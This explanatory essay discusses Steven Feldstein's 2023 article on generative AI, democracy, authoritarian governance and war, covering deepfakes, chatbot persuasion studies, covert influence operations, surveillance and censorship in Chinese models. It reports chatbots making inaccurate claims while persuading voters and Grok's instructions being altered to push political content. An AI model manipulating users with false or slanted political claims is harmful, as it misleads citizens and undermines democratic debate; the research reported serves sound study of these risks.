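# Steven Feldstein's "The Consequences of Generative AI for Democracy, Governance and War"

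## The article, its author and its main claims

*The Consequences of Generative AI for Democracy, Governance and War* (2023) is an article by Steven Feldstein, an American scholar of technology and foreign policy. It appeared in volume 65, number 5 of *Survival* (October–November 2023), the bimonthly journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a charity that researches political and military conflict. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code from patterns learned from large amounts of data. Feldstein examined the uses and risks of this software in the fields named in the title. The following account of the article's content relies on two short descriptions, the publisher's summary of the issue and a notice from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Washington think tank where Feldstein works.

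*Survival* is a journal for people who follow strategy and diplomacy. The issue with Feldstein's article also included one by Kimberly Marten on the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group after its leader's death, and one by David Gompert and Martin Libicki proposing a new American way of war. Feldstein's was the only article with AI in its title.

### Feldstein and the moment of publication

Feldstein came to the subject from government. According to *Bytes and Bullets* (2026), a talk notice from Tulsa CFR, a foreign-affairs society in Oklahoma, he has held foreign-policy posts at the State Department, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations and the US Agency for International Development, and a chair of public affairs at Boise State University. His best-known book, *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), won the 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order. Digital repression is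 a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate or deter its opponents. Feldstein now directs Carnegie's program on democracy, conflict and governance, and St. Martin's Press scheduled his next book, on technology and war, for 2026.

Feldstein had been writing about AI for years before ChatGPT, but mostly about a different sort of AI. In an article on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2019), he set aside the question of what "AI" means and looked at the practical effects of technologies made possible by more data from public and private sources, better machine learning (programs that improve by finding patterns in data) and faster processors. As late as May 2023, Gould's interview with him about autocrats' use of AI, *The other AI* (2023), opened with an example from Russia of facial recognition software, which identifies people but doesn't write speeches or imitate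 voices.

Large language models entered public life in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one. A large language model is a generative AI system that developers train to predict text, after which it can answer questions, write and carry out tasks. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in early 2023 and, according to *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), immediately made defenders of democracy more anxious. They were already uneasy because elected leaders in several countries were using legal means to undermine democratic freedoms, and a few technology companies had gained a great deal of power over daily life, partly through older and cruder AI.

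Many others were writing on the subject when Feldstein's article appeared. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had come out that January, and the Journal of Democracy's *Will AI End Democracy?* (2023), published the same month as Feldstein's article, collected essays on authoritarian data, job losses and the redesign of democratic institutions. Most of this writing was prediction, because the technology had been in wide use for less than a year.

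### The premise, and what the title covers

Feldstein starts from the view that the potential impact of generative AI on politics, governance and war is, in the words of Carnegie's notice, "enormous" and also "the subject of considerable speculation informed by few hard facts". The admission that there were few hard facts is unusual for an article about consequences, but it was fair. Facial recognition, an older technology, had left more evidence to study. Gould cites a Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, which showed that police had used cameras and facial recognition to arrest hundreds of people. Nobody had a comparable body of cases for generative AI in October 2023.

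The article's worry about democracy is mainly about deception. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with the intention to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. It need not contain falsehoods, since a thousand fake accounts can repeat a true story. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* examined how models that write original text could change such campaigns, and what defenders could do about it. A separate worry is that if citizens get their information from a handful of privately owned models, the owners gain influence over public debate even if nobody is trying to deceive.

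"Governance" is the vaguest of the three topics in the title. It can mean how governments rule, including how authoritarian ones control their people, or the rules that governments make for AI. One of the Journal of Democracy essays, by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, connects the two meanings. They argued that autocracies have an advantage in AI because they collect valuable data from open societies, while democracies train their own systems on data distorted by repression. If they are right, censorship in one country affects a model's answers in another, and a democracy can't fix this by regulating only its own companies.

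An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is military software that sorts data and suggests targets or plans, leaving the formal decision to a person. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), a research and advocacy group, notes that international debate over the past ten years has concentrated on autonomy in weapons. Generative AI fits that debate rather badly, because a language model's obvious military use is decision support, such as summarising reports and drafting plans for a headquarters. The person who signs off on its suggestions may have little time to question them. The Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) describes AI moving from laboratories into operational command systems. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, consider what happens when AI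 enters deliberations over whether to go to war.

### What would count as evidence

Feldstein can call the impact "enormous" even though there are few facts about it, largely because he is describing a "potential" impact. Forecasts about generative AI combine claims about what the software can do, who will use it, and what will follow, and a writer can have good evidence for one of these while guessing at the others.

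Capability is the easiest to check. Researchers can test in days whether a model can write a convincing false news report. Demonstrations still need care, as a case from May 2026 shows. Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The researchers Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. Google did not release the prompt, code or logs, and reported no check on whether the agents had copied one of the student operating systems that are easy to find online. An earlier run had apparently involved cheating. The reviewers still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck, and they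 credited Google for publishing the cost.

The same questions apply to a demonstration of automated propaganda as to one involving an operating system: how much human help it needed, how many attempts it took and what it cost. Cost probably matters most. Governments have always been able to hire people to write propaganda, so what would change politics is AI that does it well for very little money. Evidence about capabilities also goes out of date quickly. Any tests that Feldstein or others could have run in October 2023 would have been on systems that are now several generations old, and limits observed then are weak evidence about current models.

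Claims about users need another sort of evidence, such as court files, procurement records, leaked documents, or reports from companies that have caught someone misusing their products. But the people of most interest are often hiding, so a lack of documented cases could mean either that few groups have adopted the tools or that investigators can't recognise the output. The cases that are documented may over-represent clumsy operators.

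Consequences are the hardest to establish, because they require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If investigators prove that a foreign agency sent a million AI-written messages to voters, they have established use, but counting messages won't show whether any votes changed. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* argues that trouble with detecting, attributing and measuring AI-driven manipulation is no reason to think its impact is small, which sceptics sometimes miss. Methods for measuring the effects have lagged behind the technology, and the public has had it for only a short time. The argument is right, but the same trouble is no reason to think the impact is large either, so its size remains very uncertain.

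The uncertainty is greater for slow effects. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) urges readers, now that the 2024 elections are over, to turn to longer-term risks such as a concentration of wealth and power that leaves only the façade of democracy. Such a change can't be measured at a single election, and AI would be one cause among several.

### How fast the technology spreads

How soon these consequences could arrive depends on how fast people and institutions adopt the technology. Feldstein's later work tends to suggest that adoption is fast. Carnegie's summary of *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, by Feldstein and Shreya Joshi, describes AI as having "proliferated extensively" and as a crucial tool of repression that also helps activists to organise. The summary of his testimony on military AI describes "accelerating proliferation" and norms that have not kept up.

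Individuals have adopted generative AI widely and quickly, which is unsurprising for a product that needs only an internet connection, but institutions have been slower. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that many "speed limits" stand between a new AI capability and its economic impact. Somebody has to build a usable product, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. A model that can do a task in a laboratory may therefore take years to change how people do that task at work. On this view, the pace of change in society depends on how quickly people and organisations change, so rapid progress in the models is not enough by itself.

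In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted their account of its slow effects on work. He cited ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. He was relying on the figures available that spring, and national averages can look normal while particular occupations change a good deal. We can also learn almost nothing about politics or war from them.

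Kapoor and Narayanan place a limit on their own argument that is more important for Feldstein's subject. They note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. In their view, the risk of misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders and how well society has prepared. They also expect capabilities to spread quickly. The core techniques of AI are widely known and rival states can match the leading systems within months, whereas nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, remove another barrier because anyone with the hardware can run and alter them without a company's permission.

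Thompson objects that AI is an abnormal technology because its abilities emerge unpredictably, sometimes surprising its developers, which makes the history of earlier inventions a poor guide to its risks. Kapoor and Narayanan reply mainly about remedies. They think that restricting what companies may release would have serious drawbacks and be easy to get around, and they would prefer that governments strengthen society's defences. Much of Thompson's worry remains, because defences also take time to build, and the organisations that have to build them face the same limits as everyone else on how quickly they can change.

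On this argument, the speed of adoption varies across Feldstein's three fields. A small group running fake accounts or writing malicious code can adopt a new model the week it comes out. An army has to buy the system, connect it to classified networks, train officers and decide who answers for mistakes. Even so, AI has moved into command systems, as the Global Challenges Foundation describes. Authoritarian governments are harder to classify. Their ministries face the usual bureaucratic delays, but Gould reports that autocrats have already invested heavily in AI applications for repression. In May 2023, Gould described connecting state surveillance systems to the digital environments people live in as still an emerging opportunity. Such governments could add a language model to systems they already run, in which case some of the slow work of adoption is behind them.

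## Disinformation, elections and private control of AI models

Even if propagandists adopt new models quickly, several other things have to happen before an election suffers. False content has to become cheaper to produce or more convincing. It has to reach voters and change what some of them think or do. Then it has to sway enough of them to alter a result, or leave people so unsure of what is real that they stop trusting true information too. The evidence is good for the early steps but much weaker for the later ones.

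Feldstein complained of "few hard facts" shortly before a large test of generative AI's effects on disinformation. By the end of 2024, 71% of people living in democracies would have the chance to vote in a national election. In a September essay in Fortune (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier called generative AI uniquely suited to online propaganda but admitted that its effects on disinformation were unclear.

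### Cheap fakes in Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovak law bans campaigning and election coverage just before a vote, which made it hard to spread a rebuttal. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with about 23% of the vote, five points ahead of Progressive Slovakia. Smer had led the polls for most of the year, and nobody has separated the recording's effect from other influences on the result, although people sometimes cite this as the first election that a deepfake swung.

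The New Hampshire case better shows how little a fake can cost. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. The man who made the audio told reporters that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Biden still won easily as a write-in candidate. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The threat of such a fine would be less of a deterrent to someone working from abroad.

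Quality is no longer much of an obstacle either, at least in text. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* describes a study in which a language model answered audience questions in the style of public figures who had appeared on the BBC's *Question Time*. The 948 Britons who rated the real and imitation answers scored the imitations higher on all three qualities.

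### Why 2024 was quieter than people feared

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the 2023 and 2024 elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators greatly overestimated AI's influence on the results. They think politicians' willingness to lie and break norms was much more important. They accept that good fakes are now cheap to make, and even think the savings help propagandists more than newsrooms, because newsrooms have reputations to protect.

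Their main reason is that attention is scarce. A false video has no effect unless someone watches it, and voters in an election already have more messages than they can take in. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to seek it out, and they could find plenty online before generative AI. Producing more adds little unless people want more. Misinformation also doesn't have to be well made, since an old photograph with a false caption is often enough. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect when little other information is circulating. Slovakia's pre-election silence comes fairly close to that situation.

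They also doubt that political messages persuade many people, whether a person or an AI writes them. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Another team removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly.

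This is a strong case against the apocalyptic predictions of 2023, but a weaker guide to later elections. The field experiments tested ordinary campaigning, so they apply to AI only if AI output works like an ordinary ad, and an average effect near zero could still mean a few thousand votes in a close race. Simon and Altay also say that they were sceptical before the 2024 results came in, and much of their argument rests on older research into media effects. American campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising in 2024, so we can't learn much from its failure to make a difference there.

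### The 2026 midterms

Political advertisers spent far more on ads containing AI material in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that sponsors had spent at least $19.7 million on such ads by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September it had counted 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220 videos and $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024 (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The total after the election was $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026, citing the journalism institute Poynter). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated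 with the Republican Party.

The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and watching for visuals that look synthetic, then uses an outside estimate of what the sponsor spent on each ad. It counts the full amount whether AI made a single handshake or put invented words in an opponent's mouth. The group says its totals are too low because no federal rule requires disclosure and much AI editing is invisible. It also described this tracking as new in May 2026, so a less thorough search in 2024 may account for some of the increase. The May figure was equivalent to about 1% of ad spending in congressional and governors' races up to that point.

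More than 70% of the 220 videos had no disclosure that they used AI. The share among all such ads is probably higher, because the researchers searched partly by looking for disclosures.

Some of the ads were deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, an ad by the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more videos mocking him. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". PolitiFact adds that both parties had used the technology in the Texas primaries.

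In 2023 most of the worry was about anonymous fakes that spread by themselves, but in Texas a named campaign paid to show voters a fabrication. Paying for airtime solves much of the attention problem that Simon and Altay describe, so their argument about reach doesn't apply here. Their argument about persuasion may still apply, because a paid deepfake is still an ad, and ads usually have little effect. An invented confession may work better than an ordinary attack ad. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that the false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI. But nobody has yet shown that these ads won votes that ordinary ones would not have.

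### Persuasion by conversation

The better evidence that AI can persuade comes from chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments that recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. In one of the experiments, over a third of the effect remained a month later.

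The models were most persuasive when they supplied information. Those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those instructed only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people had feared most, never added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no clear gain from customised messages. It also found none from interaction, whereas in the British experiments a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The British result probably deserves more weight because of the size of its sample.

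When the models gave more information, they also tended to make more errors, possibly because a model that makes 22 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

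Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion in four experiments on real votes: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the national-election experiments, participants had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Their preferences shifted more than researchers usually find with video ads, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, pro-Trump bots moved Harris supporters in the US experiment, and vice versa. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it's unclear how far the results apply to a real campaign.

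Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could change behaviour using real petitions, which participants signed with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a model raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a non-political conversation. Supplying information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause, which looks more like mobilisation than persuasion. That could well matter in an election, where much of a campaign's work is getting supporters to vote, although signing a petition takes much less effort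 than voting.

All these experiments are limited by the fact that the researchers paid people for their attention. Both of Hackenburg's teams say that it may be hard to get voters into long political conversations with a chatbot otherwise. Getting people's attention is therefore still a problem, and probably the main constraint for a campaign or a foreign agency. It constrains a company much less if people already consult its chatbot every day.

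### Covert campaigns from abroad

The Carnegie Endowment argued in December 2024 that generative AI helps autocratic governments interfere in other countries, because it can produce misleading content faster than governments and societies can respond. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models to write posts and comments. It said none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. In April 2025 Anthropic described an operator for hire who had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

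Going by these reports, AI has made covert campaigns cheaper to run, but they still struggle to find an audience. But the companies can see only what happens on their own services, so an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware won't appear in any company's threat report. The lack of viral posts may also be weak evidence that campaigns are failing, because a network that builds up credible accounts over months isn't necessarily trying to go viral.

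### Denying genuine recordings

Deepfakes can also help a politician who has been caught on a real recording, because the politician can claim that it is fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was an AI fake. Thousands of people had been there and reporters had filmed it, so the claim was easy to disprove. It would be much harder to prove that a private conversation recorded on one person's phone was real.

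Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, thinks the most serious risk is that recordings will become weaker evidence. Courts, newsrooms and election officials built their procedures on the assumption that faking a recording took skill and money. Once anyone can make a convincing fake, a sensible person should give every recording less weight, including genuine ones.

Some invented numbers show how large the loss could be. Suppose a voter thinks an allegation is as likely to be true as false, and that a recording supporting it is 20 times as likely to turn up if the allegation is true than if it's false. Hearing the recording should make the voter about 95% confident. If easier forgery cuts that ratio from 20 to 2, the same recording should make the voter only about 67% confident, and the politician benefits from the added doubt without faking anything.

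Ferrara warns that people may believe convincing fakes, or may believe nothing, including true evidence. The argument is sound, but it explains how trust could fall without measuring whether it has. In one of Ferrara's main cases, the problem was too much trust. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a video meeting with fake versions of senior colleagues. Voters are clearly worried. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. But people who expect misinformation don't necessarily reject genuine evidence, and it is reasonable to double-check a suspicious video.

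### The power of a few companies

Another worry is who owns the models. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes an oligopoly of technology companies that controls almost every stage of a model's development, from computing infrastructure to training data, with minimal public oversight. Small choices these companies make in training could affect what millions of people read about politics.

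Some evidence suggests that the choices matter. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* lists systematic ideological biases, which vary with a model's training, among the known risks of language models. Training also affects persuasiveness. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI added after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart, a larger gap than the gain the researchers predicted from using 100 times as much computing power. The more persuasive version was less accurate, and outsiders can't inspect the training that made the difference.

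The clearest cases of an owner's influence involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That July, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed the instructions again. Both episodes show that someone inside a company can easily alter what a chatbot tells the public, and that crude alterations get noticed quickly. A slight, consistent bias in how a model describes two political parties would be much harder to spot, and there is little evidence on whether any company has tried to introduce one.

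One reply is that nobody can monopolise a technology that anyone can download. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model from Meta and added a second model that scored at least 12 replies at each turn and picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive ability is therefore not limited to the largest companies.

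This addresses only part of the worry. A company's influence over debate comes from its audience at least as much as from the quality of its model, and most people will use whatever assistant is already on their phone or in their search engine. Competition helps if users can notice a slant and are willing to switch. Open-weight models also have a drawback, because the covert operators described above can use the same method that lets a small group match a large company.

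Others would rather shape how democracies use these systems. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists the concentration of power among the risks but still argues for AI that helps citizens deliberate, while people make the decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees similar promise, since language models can summarise the arguments of very large groups, but warns that such projects could leave the infrastructure for public deliberation under private control.

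### What the new rules cover

Lawmakers have acted most on deepfakes. At least 29 American states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads that don't disclose their use of AI. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring people who publish deepfakes to label them, with some exceptions. It also requires chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

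California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The laws are aimed at catastrophes such as mass deaths or enormous financial damage, a definition that would not cover a chatbot that nudged millions of voters towards one party.

The AI Act comes closest to dealing with company power. Under the Act, systems meant to influence how people vote count as high-risk, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess risks to society as a whole. The EU's voluntary code of practice for those developers lists harmful manipulation as one such risk. A general chatbot with a mild political slant probably wouldn't count as meant to influence votes, however many people used it. None of the three laws limits how large a share of the public one company's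 chatbot may serve, or requires the company to publish how it trains the model to handle political questions.

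## Surveillance, censorship and propaganda under authoritarian governments

Voters in a democracy can ignore a campaign's messages or switch to another chatbot, but an authoritarian government can ban chatbots, tell companies what the permitted ones must not discuss, and arrest people for what they write. Many writers expect generative AI to make such control cheaper and more thorough. Feldstein had argued since 2019 that older kinds of AI were already doing this, and most of the solid evidence is still about those older kinds.

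### Feldstein's theory of AI and repression

In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein names three advantages that AI gives an autocrat. It costs less than traditional surveillance, it works particularly well against challengers from outside the regime, and it eases a principal–agent problem. A ruler (the principal) who wants to put down a protest depends on soldiers and police (the agents), who may refuse to shoot or may take power themselves. Software that finds the organisers before the protest starts lets the ruler rely on fewer soldiers and police.

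In the May 2023 interview with Gould, Feldstein said that autocrats most often lost power in coups from 1945 to the late 1980s. After the Cold War, the threat shifted towards challengers outside the regime, through mass revolts and lost elections, so rulers needed ways to watch and manage whole populations. He said they use AI mainly to track discontent and control protest, to hold down restive regions such as Xinjiang (home of China's Uyghur minority), and to improve propaganda. Language models came up only late in the interview, mostly as a worry about democracies.

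The theory is plausible, but much of the early evidence was about purchases. Feldstein's (2019) *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* opened with a Malaysian security force's partnership with the Chinese company Yitu, Singapore's plans for facial recognition on lampposts, and a reported deal between another Chinese firm and Zimbabwe's government. A contract shows that a government wants a system, but not that the system works or that police have used it against dissidents. AI also may not solve the loyalty problem, because somebody still has to make the arrests and the ruler now depends on engineers and contractors too.

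### What language models add to surveillance

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was at a march, but not to find out what people are saying to each other about the next one. That used to require officials to read people's messages or programs to search them for banned words, which people learned to avoid. Chinese internet users complaining about "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship, wrote "river crab", which sounds the same in Mandarin. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, an account of AI in six autocracies, Chinese platforms once employed thousands of people to catch such tricks and now leave most of that work to software that can interpret context. The same ability allows a language model to summarise a long phone call or find the few complaints among ten thousand that look like the start of a protest.

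A leak provides some of the best public evidence that someone in China has built a system like this. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on an unsecured database of 133,000 pieces of Chinese text, some as recent as December 2024, assembled to teach a language model to flag sensitive material. The examples went well beyond banned names and included a complaint about police officers extorting money from business owners and another about rural poverty. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the database, so the leak shows that the method exists but not how widely it is used. Chinese platforms have a reason to buy such a system, because the law makes them responsible for what their users post, and Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, analyse an automated censorship system that a Chinese company developed and sells.

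OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, whose users wanted help planning surveillance and profiling critics. One user had ChatGPT draft a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would track Uyghurs' movements, check them against police records and warn the authorities when they travelled. Others worked on a tool for monitoring social media. But according to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*, OpenAI said that these users had not done the monitoring with its models, and that it could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the tool. These requests are good evidence of what some officials or contractors want, but people who write proposals tend to exaggerate, and many proposals are never carried out.

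Surveillance systems that appear new may also be based on older plans. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* cites a reported Egyptian system that scans social media for 26 topics, from defamation of religion to calls for protests. Amnesty International described an Egyptian plan with 26 such topics in 2014, long before modern language models existed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains stronger evidence. A person tied to Chinese law enforcement regularly used ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and silence critics of China at home and abroad. The reports described work already under way, and investigators found matching material online. But the operations employed hundreds of people and used ChatGPT mostly for office work. OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, called them "resource intensive",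 according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), which suggests that repression still takes substantial resources despite AI.

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, want American AI companies to do more to stop this sort of misuse. Refusals probably deter some users, but the operators in the February case also used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which OpenAI does not control.

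Russia has achieved less than its officials' announcements suggest. In July the head of its Investigative Committee said that AI was helping investigators get through terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects. Yet The Insider reports that as of May 2026 only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI. The security service, the FSB, also commissioned a system called Spider to collect news, combine it with the FSB's own files, identify activists and forecast protests. The contractor, which had won large state contracts through ties to former officials, couldn't build a stable version. The FSB suspended the project, and its officers still draft their daily summaries with older tools. A ruler who hopes AI will reduce his dependence on the police may therefore come to depend on contractors like this one. Newer software has still helped Russian surveillance by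 turning intercepted phone calls into text that the authorities can search and analyse. The Insider is a Russian outlet in exile and a critic of the Kremlin, so it has no obvious reason to play down the danger.

The best-documented Iranian system uses cameras with facial recognition to identify women without headscarves in cars, shopping centres and streets, and it doesn't need generative AI. The state can then issue fines, block bank accounts and send court summonses remotely. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was also using drones to enforce the headscarf law. Of the systems described here, this one probably comes closest to Feldstein's idea of repression with fewer police officers.

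### Propaganda at home

Large autocracies could produce propaganda in volume before generative AI. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated from leaked emails that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Government employees wrote most of them, and they usually changed the subject with cheerful remarks instead of arguing with critics. A language model could write such posts for almost nothing, but the labour was already cheap, and posts meant to distract don't need to be well written.

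The gain is probably larger for a small government, or for work in languages that few officials speak. An interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes China expanding its opinion-monitoring software in minority languages to follow Tibetans and Uyghurs abroad. Many of the documented cases of AI-written propaganda also come from operations abroad. In *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, Langmoen investigates one such case, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create fake journalists.

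Governments can also benefit from the liar's dividend. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with permanent doubt. We know very little about whether this works on domestic audiences, partly because independent surveys are hard to run in autocracies and respondents have good reasons not to answer honestly.

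### Why rulers fear chatbots

Generative AI can also produce things that a regime forbids. In April 2023 the Russian lawmaker Sergey Mironov complained that Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator from the bank Sberbank, kept producing negative pictures of Russia. He had asked for images with the letter Z, a symbol of support for the invasion of Ukraine, and got dystopian or surreal ones. According to Beyer's *An Ambivalent Alliance*, users later noticed that the prompt "Z Patriot" kept producing the same few pictures of very muscular men. Image generators normally vary their output, so Beyer inferred that the developers had preset these results, possibly under state pressure. That seems likely, although nobody has produced a government order. The fix was also crude and covered only a few prompts.

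China's government tried to deal with the problem through regulation. Draft rules in 2023 would have required companies to submit security assessments before offering generative AI to the public, and to make sure its output followed "Socialist Core Values". The final rules, issued that July, forbid content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines social stability. In practice, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model produces. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second requirement suggests that regulators also worry about chatbots that refuse too much to be useful.

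In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five non-Chinese models, asking each question many times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate than those of the other models.

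Refusals could come from deliberate restrictions or, as Yang and Roberts would predict, from training data that censorship had already distorted. The gap between Chinese and foreign models persisted when the questions were in English, where the training data should be more varied, so deliberate restrictions probably explain a good part of the gap. Many of the models tested are now old, and current refusal rates could be quite different.

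These restrictions stay in the models when people use them in other countries. DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, together supplied 21% of the text processed through the American marketplace OpenRouter in June 2026, up from 4% in January 2025. Someone with enough skill can remove the censorship from an open-weight model, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, but most users will use the model without changing it.

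Chatbots are hard to censor fully because no censor can list every question in advance, and DeepSeek answered most of Pan and Xu's questions. Truex notes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* that optimists expect chatbots to undermine dictatorships for this reason. But a government can tolerate some leaks. China also requires generative AI services to verify users' identities, so a person who asks a Chinese chatbot about a massacre may create a record of having asked.

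### Prediction errors

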